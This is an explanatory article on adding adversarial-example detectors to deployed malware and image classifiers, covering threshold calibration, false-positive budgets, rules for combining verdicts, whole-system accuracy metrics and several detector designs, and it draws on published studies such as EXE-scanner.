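# Add-on adversarial detectors for a deployed classifier, and how to set their thresholds

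## Why add a detector instead of retraining the classifier

An add-on detector is a second machine-learning model that runs alongside or after a deployed classifier, called the base classifier, and flags inputs that someone has probably manipulated to fool the classifier. Adding the detector leaves the base classifier's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. The two models and a rule for combining their outputs make up the system. The main alternative is adversarial training, in which developers retrain or fine-tune the base classifier on manipulated inputs.

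A case from 2019 shows why an operator might want an add-on. On 18 July, the security firm Skylight Cyber disclosed a way around CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. According to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability note from CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, simple changes to known malware made the product mistake it for benign software. Skylight reported success with about 85% of the malicious files it tried, while Cylance reported 50% in its own tests.

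Within days, BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, said that it had added tampering checks to the component that extracts features from a file, strengthened the model, and removed the features most open to manipulation. Companies that only ran the product could not make these changes themselves. They could wait for the patch, but CERT/CC thought it unclear whether the patch would stop all similarly easy methods, and advised operators to add another layer of detection around the product, for instance at the web proxy or the mail server. *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, referred administrators to CERT/CC's note. An add-on detector is such a layer, built specifically for this kind of evasion. *Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) proposed one for Windows programs, called EXE-scanner.

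### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. For images, researchers usually limit how much pixel values may change. An altered malicious program must still run and do its harm. Malware can also go undetected without being altered in this way. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first, and some of those files may simply have been new. An add-on detector looks for manipulation, so it may not flag a file that is only new.

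Most classifiers used as detectors output a score, and the system raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Here are ten invented files with their scores.

| File | What it is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | malware | 0.98 |
| B | malware | 0.93 |
| C | benign | 0.88 |
| D | malware | 0.81 |
| E | malware | 0.64 |
| F | benign | 0.47 |
| G | malware: an altered copy of A | 0.30 |
| H | benign | 0.22 |
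| I | benign | 0.10 |
| J | benign | 0.03 |

The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of malicious files that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign files that do. At a threshold of 0.90, two of the five malicious files and none of the benign files raise an alarm, so the true-positive rate is 40% and the false-positive rate is 0%. At 0.60, the rates are 80% and 20%. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. In the table, the malicious file scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the area is 0.84. The area also covers many thresholds that no antivirus vendor would use. For malware, the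 useful part of the curve is its far left edge, where false positives are rare.

File G is the adversarial example. The alteration lowered its score from 0.98 to 0.30. To catch it by moving the threshold alone, an operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.30, which would also flag two of the five benign files. The attacker did not need so large a drop, since any score just under the threshold avoids an alarm. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports a detector with its threshold set at a 1% false-positive rate, whose detection rate on 111 malware files fell from 88.29% to 50.45% when benign padding made up a quarter of the model's input. The padding changed few of the model's individual answers about a file, but small shifts were enough to move scores below the threshold.

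Threshold calibration means choosing the threshold from data with known labels. To meet a target false-positive rate, the operator needs only benign files. The operator scores a calibration set of benign samples that were not used in training, then sets the threshold so that the permitted share of them scores above it. Probability calibration is a different operation that adjusts the scores to behave like probabilities, so that about 80% of the files scoring 0.8 really are malware. If every score in the table were squared, the scores could no longer be read as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.36 would flag the same files that 0.60 flags now. Probabilities also depend on how common malware is, whereas the false-positive rate at a given threshold depends only on the benign files.

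The calibration data must also be separate from the test data. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) found in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* that earlier malware studies had either set their thresholds using the test set or not said how they set them. Using the test set relies on information an operator never has, and in their measurements it could cause a relative error of 35% or more in the reported detection rate.

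### The false-positive budget

The required threshold depends on the false-positive budget, the highest false-positive rate the operator accepts for the whole system. In malware detection this budget is very small because nearly everything a detector examines is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues cite a ratio of about 80 benign files to each malicious one on a network. If a detector examines 80,000 benign files and 1,000 malicious ones and catches 90% of the malware, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 800 false alarms alongside 900 correct ones. At 0.1% there are 80 false alarms, and at 0.001% there is fewer than one. Nguyen and colleagues report that production systems aim for a rate of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less.

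The right false-alarm rate depends on how many items the detector checks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages in two settings. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, a rate of 0.1% meant about two false alarms a day, while a single company could run the same detector at 10% and see only 1.24 a day. The volume of command lines is much higher. In *SENTINEL* (2026), a threshold that flags roughly 5% of benign Windows commands means thousands of alerts a day at the scale of a large enterprise. An antivirus engine that checks programs on every customer's machine is much closer to the command-line case.

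Allowing fewer false positives reduces the share of malware a classifier detects. The base classifier in Kozak and colleagues' experiments caught 90.88% of unmodified malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, 52.44% at 0.1% and 37.46% at 0.01%. A lower false-positive rate also requires a higher threshold, which makes evasion easier because the attacker doesn't have to lower the score as far.

### Reasons to leave the base classifier alone

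The reason people give most readily for adding a detector is that retraining takes too much computing time, but fine-tuning the classifier can be faster than training a detector. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, point out that the AV-TEST Institute sees around 450,000 new malware samples a day and that vendors' datasets can grow to billions of examples, which makes full retraining impractical. When Kozak and colleagues timed the options on one workstation, training the plugin detector took 290 seconds, retraining the base classifier from scratch with manipulated files included took 1,374, and fine-tuning it took 24. Those timings exclude testing the changed model and shipping it to customers, which may well take more effort than the training. Still, for an operator who owns the model and worries only about computing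 time, fine-tuning is the better choice.

A stronger reason to add a detector is lack of access to the classifier. The operators in the Cylance case couldn't retrain the model because they didn't have its weights, and the same is true of anyone else who buys a closed product. A plugin can work from the classifier's verdicts alone. Kozak and colleagues attached theirs to ten commercial antivirus engines on VirusTotal by passing it the files that each engine had classified as benign.

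Retraining may also mean repeating an outside assessment or internal sign-off, because new weights make the classifier a different version from the one that passed. An add-on detector leaves the base classifier unchanged, so an approval of the classifier as a component still holds. But an approval of the verdicts that users receive may not hold, because the detector changes some of them.

### Flips after an update

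The remaining reason is that a better model can be worse on particular files. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, gave the problem its current formulation. They defined a negative flip as a sample that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate as the share of all test samples for which this happens. Software engineers call this sort of deterioration after an update a regression. Average accuracy hides it, because

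new accuracy = old accuracy − negative flip rate + positive flip rate,

where positive flips are old mistakes that the new model corrects. Any number of new errors can disappear behind a slightly larger number of repairs. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the validation images. If half of those differences go each way, replacing one model with the other breaks 5.2% of all images for no gain whatever.

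Retraining malware classifiers also introduces new errors. In *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, Krisiloff (2019) retrained a malware classifier on its own past mistakes and raised its accuracy from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new model misclassified 246 files, 0.12% of the test set, that the old one had classified correctly. Given the accuracy gain, it corrected nearly three errors for each one it introduced. Ghiani and colleagues reported larger regressions on Android, where up to 3–6% of previously detected malware went undetected after an update.

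The two kinds of error do different damage. A malware flip is a malicious file that the old system caught and the updated one misses. Attackers already have the file, and customers had good reason to think they were protected from it. Signatures, which match known files exactly, can cover the original but fail on slightly modified copies. Ghiani and colleagues note that a few Android families stay dominant for years by producing such variants. A goodware flip is a new false alarm on a benign program. If the program is a system utility, blocking it can crash the machine. Goodware flips also disrupt whatever the operator has built on top of the classifier. Krisiloff gives the example of an alert rule that fires when a web address scores above 0.9, or above 0.5 if it is also on a blacklist. Retraining shifts the scores, so someone has to readjust the rule.

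Strict thresholds can make malware flips far more common. Kozak and colleagues retrained their base classifier from scratch with adversarial examples added and counted 169 malware flips at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 1% of the malicious files the old model had caught. At 0.01% they counted 2,305, about 43% of what the old model had caught at that setting. The second figure is less reliable because they set their thresholds on the same test files they used for scoring, and 0.01% of 24,202 benign files is about two files, so a couple of unusual programs could have determined the threshold. Fine-tuning caused fewer malware flips, with 31 at 1% and 242 at 0.01%. The plugin cannot cause malware flips, because it examines only files that the base classifier has passed and cannot cancel an alarm, but it can cause goodware flips.

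Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, with extra weight on samples the old one had right. This cut the negative flip rate between two trainings of one image classifier from 6.44% to 2.35% at almost the same error rate. Ghiani and colleagues roughly halved regression on Android malware with the same method. Only the vendor can use it, because customers can't train the model. Robustness can also regress. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues found image classifiers that resisted attacks better than their predecessors on average but were fooled by attacks on particular images that the older model had withstood.

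### Two kinds of attacker and one budget

The value of an add-on depends on what the attacker knows. An unaware attack is built against the base classifier alone. The attacker might alter a file until it passes a copy of the base classifier, or a similar model, and then send it to a system that also has an add-on. A detector-aware attack, also called an adaptive attack, is built to pass both. Kozak and colleagues ran both kinds of attack with many of the same file-altering programs, but in the detector-aware test a file counted as a success only if it got past both the base classifier and the add-on. An add-on in a widely sold product will probably not stay secret for long, so results against unaware attacks alone are a poor guide to how well it will work.

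Against either attacker, the operator has to set two thresholds within one false-positive budget. Under the OR rule, the system raises an alarm if either the base classifier or the add-on does. Its false-positive rate is therefore the base classifier's rate plus the added false-positive rate, which is the share of all benign inputs that the add-on flags and the base classifier passed. Suppose the budget is 0.1% and the system sees 100,000 benign files a day, which allows 100 false alarms. If the base classifier already produces 100, the add-on cannot add any without exceeding the budget. The operator can make room by raising the base threshold, but malware that scored just above the old threshold then passes the base classifier. Any of it that the add-on also misses is a malware flip, even though no weights changed. With a closed product, the operator may not be able to change the base threshold.

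## How the detector is attached and how the two verdicts are joined

An operator can put the add-on after the base classifier, beside it, or in front of it. To compare these placements, take file G from the table above, the altered malware that scores 0.30, and suppose the base threshold is 0.60.

When the add-on runs last, the base classifier gives G a score of 0.30 and passes it. The add-on then examines G and raises an alarm if its own score reaches its threshold. It never runs on a file that the base classifier has already flagged. EXE-scanner works in this order.

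When the classifier and the detector are placed side by side, both examine the same file and a rule combines their verdicts. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested Android malware detectors of this kind, which pair a malware classifier with a detector of manipulated apps. If the two models run at the same time, the answer is ready when the slower one finishes, but the system has to run both on every file.

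When the add-on comes first, G reaches the base classifier only if the add-on does not flag it. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) uses this order to filter manipulated events out of particle-physics data before classification. The drawback is that the base classifier never gives a verdict on a flagged input, so an analyst who opens a flagged file cannot see whether the base classifier would also have called it malware.

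If an alarm from either model is enough to block a file, all three arrangements block exactly the same files and differ only slightly in running time. In the earlier stream of 80,000 benign files and 1,000 malicious ones, a base classifier that catches 90% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1% passes 80,020 of the 81,000 files, because nearly all of them are benign. An add-on placed last still has to examine all the files that pass. Placing the add-on first also saves little time, since the base classifier skips only the few files that the add-on flags.

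### The OR rule and the AND rule

If two models each either raise an alarm or pass the input, there are four possible pairs of verdicts. The OR rule raises an alarm if at least one model does, and the AND rule raises one only if both do.

| Base classifier | Add-on | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| alarm | pass | alarm | pass |
| pass | alarm | alarm | pass |
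| pass | pass | pass | pass |

The OR and AND rules give different verdicts only when the models disagree. Under the OR rule, the add-on can only add alarms, so it can correct a miss or create a false alarm. Under the AND rule, it can only cancel alarms, so it can correct a false alarm or create a miss.

The AND rule cannot catch an adversarial example that has fooled the base classifier, because such an example falls in one of the bottom two rows, where the rule never raises an alarm. It also discards correct detections by the base classifier, as the ten invented files show. At a threshold of 0.60, the base classifier flags four of the five malicious files (A, B, D and E) and one benign file (C). Suppose the add-on flags G, correctly, and F, by mistake. The OR rule then catches all five malicious files with two false alarms. The AND rule raises no alarms, because the add-on detects manipulation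 and nobody altered A, B, D or E. The AND rule makes sense when both models detect the same thing and the operator wants fewer false alarms.

A simple relation connects the false-positive rates of the two rules:

OR rate + AND rate = base classifier's rate + add-on's rate.

A benign file that both models flag counts twice in the sum of their false-positive rates but only once in the OR rate. The OR rate therefore lies between the larger of the two models' rates and their sum. It is lowest when the models make their mistakes on the same benign files.

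The OR rule extends to any number of models. Crawford, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining*, proposed passing each file through several malware detectors until one flags it. A file counts as benign only if every detector passes it, which is the OR rule applied to alarms. They also suggested drawing the detectors at random from a large collection, so that an attacker cannot know which ones to prepare for. They estimated, from the verdicts of 67 VirusTotal engines on 200 altered malware files, that five random engines would detect 95% of such files and ten would detect 99.5%. The estimate used no benign files, so it doesn't measure false alarms, which they list as a drawback along with slower scanning. Ten engines that each flag 0.1% of benign files could together flag up to 1%, ten times a false-alarm budget of 0.1%.

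### EXE-scanner

Kozak and colleagues built EXE-scanner to recheck files that the base classifier has passed and block any that look adversarial, which is the OR rule. It extracts 2,381 numerical features from each file without running it. These features describe the file's size and header fields, its imported and exported functions, its sections (the blocks that hold code and data), how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look in different parts of the file, and the readable text inside. The features come from a public scheme called EMBER, which the base classifier also uses in most of the experiments.

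The model is a gradient-boosted decision tree, a sequence of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Kozak and colleagues trained it for 1,000 rounds. They also tried two simpler classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, but chose the trees because they detected more adversarial files at low false-positive rates.

EXE-scanner's training set contains goodware and adversarial malware but no ordinary malware. Kozak and colleagues expected the base classifier to stop ordinary malware before it reached EXE-scanner. Leaving it out also keeps the training focused on the attacks and the model small. Adding the 26,531 unaltered malware files from which they had made the adversarial ones increased the model's size on disk by about 32% and its training time by 9.5%.

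This reasoning gets weaker as the base threshold gets stricter. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, more than half of the ordinary malware got past the base classifier and would reach EXE-scanner. The saving in training time is also small, since 9.5% of a run of under five minutes is less than half a minute. Altered files usually keep much of the original malware, and with no unaltered malware in the training set, the model isn't trained to tell signs of manipulation from signs of malware in general. An alarm from EXE-scanner is therefore weak evidence that somebody tampered with the file. This is acceptable in a product meant to stop malicious files, and EXE-scanner did catch some ordinary malware that the base classifier had missed.

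Kozak and colleagues divided their data by date:

| Set | Goodware | Unaltered malware | Adversarial malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, before 2022 | 100,000 | none | 119,411 |
| Test, before 2022 | 24,202 | 1,930 | 14,393 |
| Test, from 2022 | 30,514 | 1,007 | 8,076 |

Each file's date is when it was first submitted to VirusTotal, because a program's author can write any creation date into the file. The later test set measures how well the models handle newer files without being updated. Eleven attack set-ups produced the adversarial files, and each original in the training set yielded 4.5 altered copies on average. The mix of files in the test sets is very different from normal traffic. In the earlier set, 40% of the files are malicious, and 88% of those are adversarial. These proportions affect overall accuracy and the share of alarms that are correct, but not the false-positive or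 detection rates.

To check their labels, Kozak and colleagues ran the unaltered malware and the benign files through ten commercial antivirus engines. They discarded any malware that more than five engines classified as harmless and any benign file that more than five classified as harmful. They later used the same ten engines as base classifiers when they paired EXE-scanner with commercial products. Because the filter had already removed the files that most of these engines got wrong, the engines' results on ordinary files probably look better than they would on an unfiltered collection.

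### After the alarm

When the add-on flags an input, the operator still has to decide what to do with it. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi join the two verdicts using a rule with three cases. If the add-on does not flag the app, the base classifier's verdict stands. If both models flag it, the system labels it malicious. If only the add-on flags it, the system treats the app as suspicious and handles it in one of two modes. Conservative mode labels the app malicious, which is the OR rule. Deferred mode sets the app aside for further analysis without a verdict.

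They compared the modes on MalScan, a dataset of 23,196 Android apps, with no attack under way. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged the top-scoring 5% of validation examples. The plain neural network without any detector had a false-positive rate of 3.13%.

| Defence | False-positive rate, deferred | False-positive rate, conservative | Apps set aside in deferred mode |
|---|---|---|---|
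| KDE | 3.17% | 5.53% | 3.71% |
| DLA | 2.61% | 4.28% | 5.54% |
| DNN+ | 2.23% | 6.22% | 4.98% |
| ICNN | 3.24% | 10.63% | 5.11% |
| PAD-SMA | 7.86% | 10.43% | 4.56% |

KDE and DLA use the network's internal activity, DNN+ adds a class for outliers, and ICNN is a separate network that takes the app's features as input. PAD-SMA combines an ICNN detector with adversarial training of both the classifier and the detector, so it is not purely an add-on.

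In deferred mode most of the rates stay close to that of the plain network, but only because the calculation leaves out the apps set aside, which analysts still have to review. If an operator deferred 5% of the 81,000 files in the earlier example, they would have about 4,000 to review. Conservative mode needs no analysts, but it turns every benign app flagged as suspicious into a false alarm. With ICNN, the false-alarm rate more than triples, and all the false-alarm rates in this mode are more than 40 times a budget of 0.1%. In return, the detectors caught almost no additional malware in this test. The plain network missed 2.13% of malicious apps, and in conservative mode the system missed 2.13% with KDE and 2.00% with ICNN. The add-ons had little to find because nobody was attacking, and an operator would see the same poor tradeoff on any day without an attack.

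The mode also changes the reported success rate of an attack. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked PAD-SMA's malware classifier without taking its detector into account, the detector flagged 96.68% of the altered apps, so the attack succeeded 3.32% of the time in conservative mode. They reported a success rate of 100% in deferred mode, because they excluded the flagged apps and all the remaining ones had fooled the classifier. Results for two defences are therefore comparable only if both count flagged inputs in the same way.

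Outside malware detection, a classifier often has no class like "malicious" to assign to a suspicious input. A traffic-sign classifier, for example, can only name signs. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let the detector refuse the input, so the system returns no label and doesn't try to recover the original one. A fallback then takes over, such as a human reviewer for content moderation, a second proof of identity for a face-recognition gate, or a safe stop for a self-driving car. They accept that the detector will refuse some clean inputs in order to refuse attacks. How much harm an unnecessary refusal does depends on the fallback, since stopping a car in traffic is far worse than requesting a PIN.

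### Measuring the whole system

A system that can reject inputs needs a different definition of accuracy. On manipulated inputs, *GAT* (2019) counts an error only when the classifier misclassifies the input and the detector fails to reject it. A system that rejects everything would get a perfect score on this measure alone. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), which treats a detector as a classifier with one extra output for "rejected", prevents this by also requiring correct labels on unaltered inputs.

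*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) turns the two requirements into measures for classifiers with many classes. System clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the base classifier labels correctly and the detector does not flag. System robust accuracy is the share of adversarial inputs that the base classifier labels correctly or the detector flags.

System robust accuracy splits into two parts. An adversarial input counts as handled if the base classifier gets it right, whatever the add-on does. If the base classifier gets it wrong, the input counts only if the add-on flags it. These two cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add:

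system robust accuracy = base robust accuracy + P(flagged and misclassified).

An adversarial input counts toward system robust accuracy if the base classifier labels it correctly or the add-on flags it. The add-on therefore cannot lower robust accuracy, and it raises it only by flagging inputs that the base classifier gets wrong. Base robust accuracy is the share of adversarial inputs that the base classifier labels correctly by itself, and the detection rate is the share of all adversarial inputs that the add-on flags. System robust accuracy is at least the larger of these two rates and at most their sum, capped at 100%. It equals the larger rate when every flagged input is also labelled correctly or every correctly labelled input is also flagged, and it equals the sum when no input is both labelled correctly and flagged.

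For malware, labelling an altered malicious file correctly means raising an alarm. The formula then gives the detection rate of the OR rule.

The overlap between the two models can matter a lot. Yun and colleagues attached their detector to three adversarially trained image classifiers and ran a detector-aware attack. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Base robust accuracy | All adversarial inputs flagged | System robust accuracy | Misclassified inputs flagged |
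|---|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 72.13% | 77.44% | 76% |
| 12.71% | 63.74% | 74.57% | 71% |
| 55.88% | 73.03% | 83.08% | 62% |

With the most robust classifier, the detector flagged 73% of all adversarial inputs but only 62% of those that had fooled the classifier. Many of the images it flagged were ones the classifier had labelled correctly. If the detector's successes had been independent of the classifier's, the system's robust accuracy would have been 88.10%. A detection rate measured over all adversarial inputs can therefore overstate how much an add-on detector helps a classifier that is already fairly robust.

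Adding a detector lowers clean accuracy by the share of clean inputs that the classifier labels correctly but the detector flags. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Yun and colleagues started from a classifier with 92.49% clean accuracy. With the detector's false-positive rate at 5%, the system's clean accuracy was 88.70%. The loss was 3.79 points rather than five because the classifier had already mislabelled some of the flagged images. Robust accuracy against PGD, an attack that alters an image in many small steps, rose from zero to 99.27%, though this attack was not adapted to the detector.

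If all failures are equally harmful, losing 3.79 points on clean inputs to gain 99.27 on adversarial ones is worthwhile only when more than about 3.7% of inputs are adversarial. Few services face attacks at that rate, so the case for an add-on with such a high false-positive rate depends on a missed attack being much more harmful than a refusal.

Counting every flag on an adversarial input as a full success is also generous. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) assigns a penalty to rejection, which can differ between applications and stays level or falls as the alteration grows. When it falls, rejecting a slightly noisy image counts as a worse outcome than rejecting a heavily altered one. The result is a curve of error rates instead of a single figure.

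### Access and running time

An operator can use an add-on only where the base classifier provides the information the add-on needs. EXE-scanner needs only the file and the verdict, so Kozak and colleagues could use one trained copy with all ten antivirus engines. An operator who also receives the base classifier's score can move the base threshold.

Many detectors for image classifiers need the base model's activations, the intermediate values that its layers compute. The detector of Yun and colleagues reads them from many layers at once. Installing it requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most closed products. It also can't run before the base classifier, because the classifier has to compute the activations first. An operator who replaces the classifier has to fit the detector again. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume that the defender has full access to the model,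 which is reasonable for a company protecting its own classifier.

The time a detector adds depends more on its type than on its position. EXE-scanner extracts one set of features and makes one prediction per file. If the base classifier uses the same features and the operator can access them, they only need to be extracted once, but with a closed product they must be extracted again.

Researchers often report an image detector's size relative to the base classifier. The detector from Yun and colleagues has 2.59 million parameters, 1.49 times as many as the classifier it was protecting, while BEYOND, which adds a separate pre-trained image model, has 11.91 times as many. These ratios depend heavily on the base classifier. One widely used pre-trained model is 31 times the size of the smallest classifier Yun and colleagues considered and about three times the size of the largest. Size is also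 a poor guide to speed. LNG, another detector, has more than three times as many parameters as Yun and colleagues' detector but needs fewer arithmetic operations (0.286 billion against 0.491 billion).

The time available varies just as widely. Zhang and colleagues put it at tens of milliseconds for a self-driving car's vision system and hundreds for content moderation or a login check. Those limits rule out defences such as randomised smoothing, which classifies hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of each input and takes a majority vote. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their detectors ran 9 to 20 times faster than randomised smoothing.

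## What the detector measures

An add-on detector gives each input a single score. What the detector measures to compute that score determines which attacks it can catch and what the operator has to supply, whether samples of attacks, access to the classifier's internals, or extra runs of the classifier. Some detectors learn to recognize the traces that known attacks leave. Others learn how the classifier's internals respond to clean inputs and flag inputs that produce a different response. A third kind changes the input slightly and checks whether the classifier's output stays stable.

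### Marks left by known attacks

The most direct method is to collect clean and adversarial inputs and train a second model to separate them. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues did this for images in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) by attaching small classifiers to the intermediate layers of an image network. Yun and colleagues point out that a detector trained on adversarial examples may not generalise to attacks that were not in its training data.

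EXE-scanner applies the same idea to Windows programs, using a file's EMBER features instead of a network's activations. Its score is higher for files that more closely resemble the adversarial malware in its training set. To find out which features mattered, Kozak and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a model's prediction into contributions from each feature. They then looked for features that matched the changes each attack tool made.

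| Attack | What it does to the file | Average edit, in bytes | Trace in the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartialDOS | rewrites part of the DOS header | 58 | none found |
| FullDOS | rewrites the whole DOS header and stub | 117 | none found |
| ExtendDOS | enlarges the DOS header and fills the new space | 713 | total size of the headers |
| FGSM | fills unused space and appends padding | 2,048 | byte counts |
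| AMG-PPO | makes edits chosen by a trained agent | 129,158 | number of printable strings |
| AMG-Random | makes the same kinds of edits at random | 159,838 | number of sections |
| GAMMA | adds sections copied from benign programs | 321,978 | number of sections |
| Gym-Malware (two versions) | adds sections and bytes, edits header fields or compresses the file | 433,600 and 438,072 | number of sections that can be read and executed |
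| MAB-Malware (two versions) | combines large edits with single-byte ones | 898,176 and 2,656,435 | file size |

The two attacks that leave no trace both change the DOS header and stub, a block kept at the start of every Windows program for compatibility with MS-DOS. An attacker can rewrite most of this block without affecting how the program runs. The EMBER header features describe other headers, and changing 58 bytes in a 500,000-byte file alters about 0.01% of the byte counts. The altered file's features are therefore almost identical to those of the original malware.

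EXE-scanner still flags many of these files, probably because it detects the underlying malware. Kozak and colleagues found several features that mattered for every attack, such as the header timestamp and resource table size, and attributed these to the original malware. The header attacks effectively added ordinary malware to the training set under another label.

The traces in the table are also weak evidence, because benign programs have sections and strings too, and can be large. Kozak and colleagues warn that relying on file size could easily cause errors on a large benign program. Some traces also depend on the attack's settings. In their experiments, GAMMA added ten sections to each file, and an attacker who added only one would raise the section count far less.

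### Distance from clean activations

Collecting attacks takes work, and no collection is complete. An operator can avoid collecting them by fitting the detector to clean inputs alone and flagging unusual inputs. Feinman and colleagues (2017) estimated how densely clean activations cluster around those of a new input. Lee and colleagues (2018) fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's activations and measured how far the input lay from the mean, relative to the distribution's spread. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) found the nearest known examples at each layer and checked whether their labels supported the predicted class.

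Methods that look up neighbours have to store many activations and search them for every new input. Some distance methods also need attack samples. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) reports that Lee and colleagues' detector used a model trained on both benign and adversarial data to combine the distances from several layers.

Raw activations are also noisy. They can vary so much among clean images of one class that the shift caused by an attack falls within that variation. Mizrahi and colleagues attached a small network, which they call an auxiliary block, to each of 12 to 16 layers of a classifier and left the classifier's weights unchanged. Each block condenses its layer's activations into a short vector and scales it to length 1, so each image becomes a point on a sphere.

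The blocks were trained on clean images with ArcFace, a loss function from face recognition. ArcFace gives each class a centre on the sphere and adds a fixed margin to the angle between an image and its class's centre. The block can reduce the loss only by moving the image well inside its class, which makes the classes compact and leaves gaps between them. An attack that moves an image from one class towards another then has to cross a gap, where it is easier to detect.

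The blocks don't flag inputs as adversarial, so Mizrahi and colleagues passed the vectors to existing detectors, including Papernot and McDaniel's detector and Deep Neural Rejection (DNR). DNR trains a classifier on each of several layers and rejects inputs on which the classifiers disagree. Mizrahi and colleagues call their method unsupervised because it uses no attack samples, but training the blocks requires class labels for the clean images. They have not yet studied attacks that target the most similar class, where the image has the shortest distance to move.

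The blocks' share of all parameters depends on the base classifier. It was at most about 1.2% with two of the three networks that Mizrahi and colleagues tried and about 25% with the third. DNR ran faster on the condensed vectors than on the raw activations in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier.

### Rebuilding earlier layers

Yun and colleagues based their detector on how an alteration to an image spreads through a network. They compared the activations of clean images and altered copies at each layer, and measured how much the difference grew or shrank from one layer to the next. They used harmless changes, such as cropping, flipping and random noise, to set a limit on the growth at each step. Averaged over 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, 3.57% of harmless changes exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 87.51% of attacks. The largest jump in an attacked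 image accounted for about 70% of the total growth on average, a pattern they call "a few large shifts".

A detector in use has no clean copy of the image to compare with, so Yun and colleagues used a prediction instead. In Recovery Testing, a small network for each of several layers rebuilds that layer's activations from those of the last layer before the output. These networks train only on clean images, so the rebuilt activations should be close to the real ones when the image is clean. A sudden shift partway through the classifier should disrupt the usual relation between early and late layers and increase the error.

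If *e* is the list of squared errors for the *m* rebuilt layers, the score is

RT = [log *m* − H(softmax(*e*))] × log(mean of *e*).

Softmax converts the errors into shares that add up to 1 and gives large errors a disproportionate share. H is the entropy of those shares, which reaches its maximum of log *m* when they are equal. The first factor is therefore zero when all layers have the same error, and it increases as one layer's error dominates the others. The second factor increases with the average error.

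Suppose four rebuilt layers each have an error of 2. The score is 0. If the third error rises to 5, the first factor becomes 0.86 and the second 1.01, for a score of 0.87. If all four errors rise to 5, the score returns to 0, although the total error is much higher. Recovery Testing is thus built to find concentrated shifts and can miss an attack that disturbs every layer equally. When the average error is below 1, the logarithm is negative, so a concentrated error lowers the score instead of raising it.

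Yun and colleagues prove a condition under which an attack must raise the rebuilding error at a layer. Suppose the error on the clean image is at most ε. If the attack moves the real activations more than 2ε farther than it moves the rebuilt ones, the new error is greater than ε, because the initial error can cancel at most ε of the difference between the two distances. The proof doesn't show how often real attacks meet this condition.

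### Testing the output and combining the scores

Recovery Testing can't check the output layer, because there is no later layer from which to rebuild it. Yun and colleagues cover it with Logit-layer Testing, named after the logits, the raw class scores that a network produces before it converts them into probabilities. The detector applies between one and six learned transformations to the image and runs the classifier on each transformed copy. For each copy it computes

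log(output entropy × output change ÷ feature change),

and the score is the average over the copies. The output entropy is high when the classifier is unsure about the original image. The output change is the squared distance between the transformed copy's class probabilities and a vector with 1 for the originally predicted class and 0 for the rest. The feature change is the average squared difference in the intermediate activations. (A tiny constant prevents the logarithm of zero.)

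Each transformation initially does nothing. Training on clean images then adjusts it to minimise this same score, which favours transformations that change the activations a lot and the prediction very little. The prediction for an adversarial image is often less stable. For example, with an entropy of 0.5 and a feature change of 4, the score is −6.7 if the prediction barely moves and the output change is 0.01, but −2.2 if the predicted class changes and the output change is 0.9. A change of class has a large effect on the score because it always produces an output change of at least 0.5.

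The entropy term gives more weight to images near a boundary between classes, where the classifier is unsure. It makes an attack harder to detect when the attack leaves the classifier confident in the wrong answer.

The two scores have different scales, so Yun and colleagues convert each into a rank among the scores of clean images. They then convert each rank into the matching value of a standard normal distribution, square the two values and add them. An image at the median of both scores gets 0. An image at the 99th percentile of Recovery Testing and the 60th of Logit-layer Testing gets 2.33² + 0.25², or about 5.5. Clean images average about 2.

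Squaring makes an image at the 1st percentile look as suspicious as one at the 99th. This helps when a concentrated error has lowered the Recovery Testing score, but the detector can also flag a clean image because its scores are unusually low.

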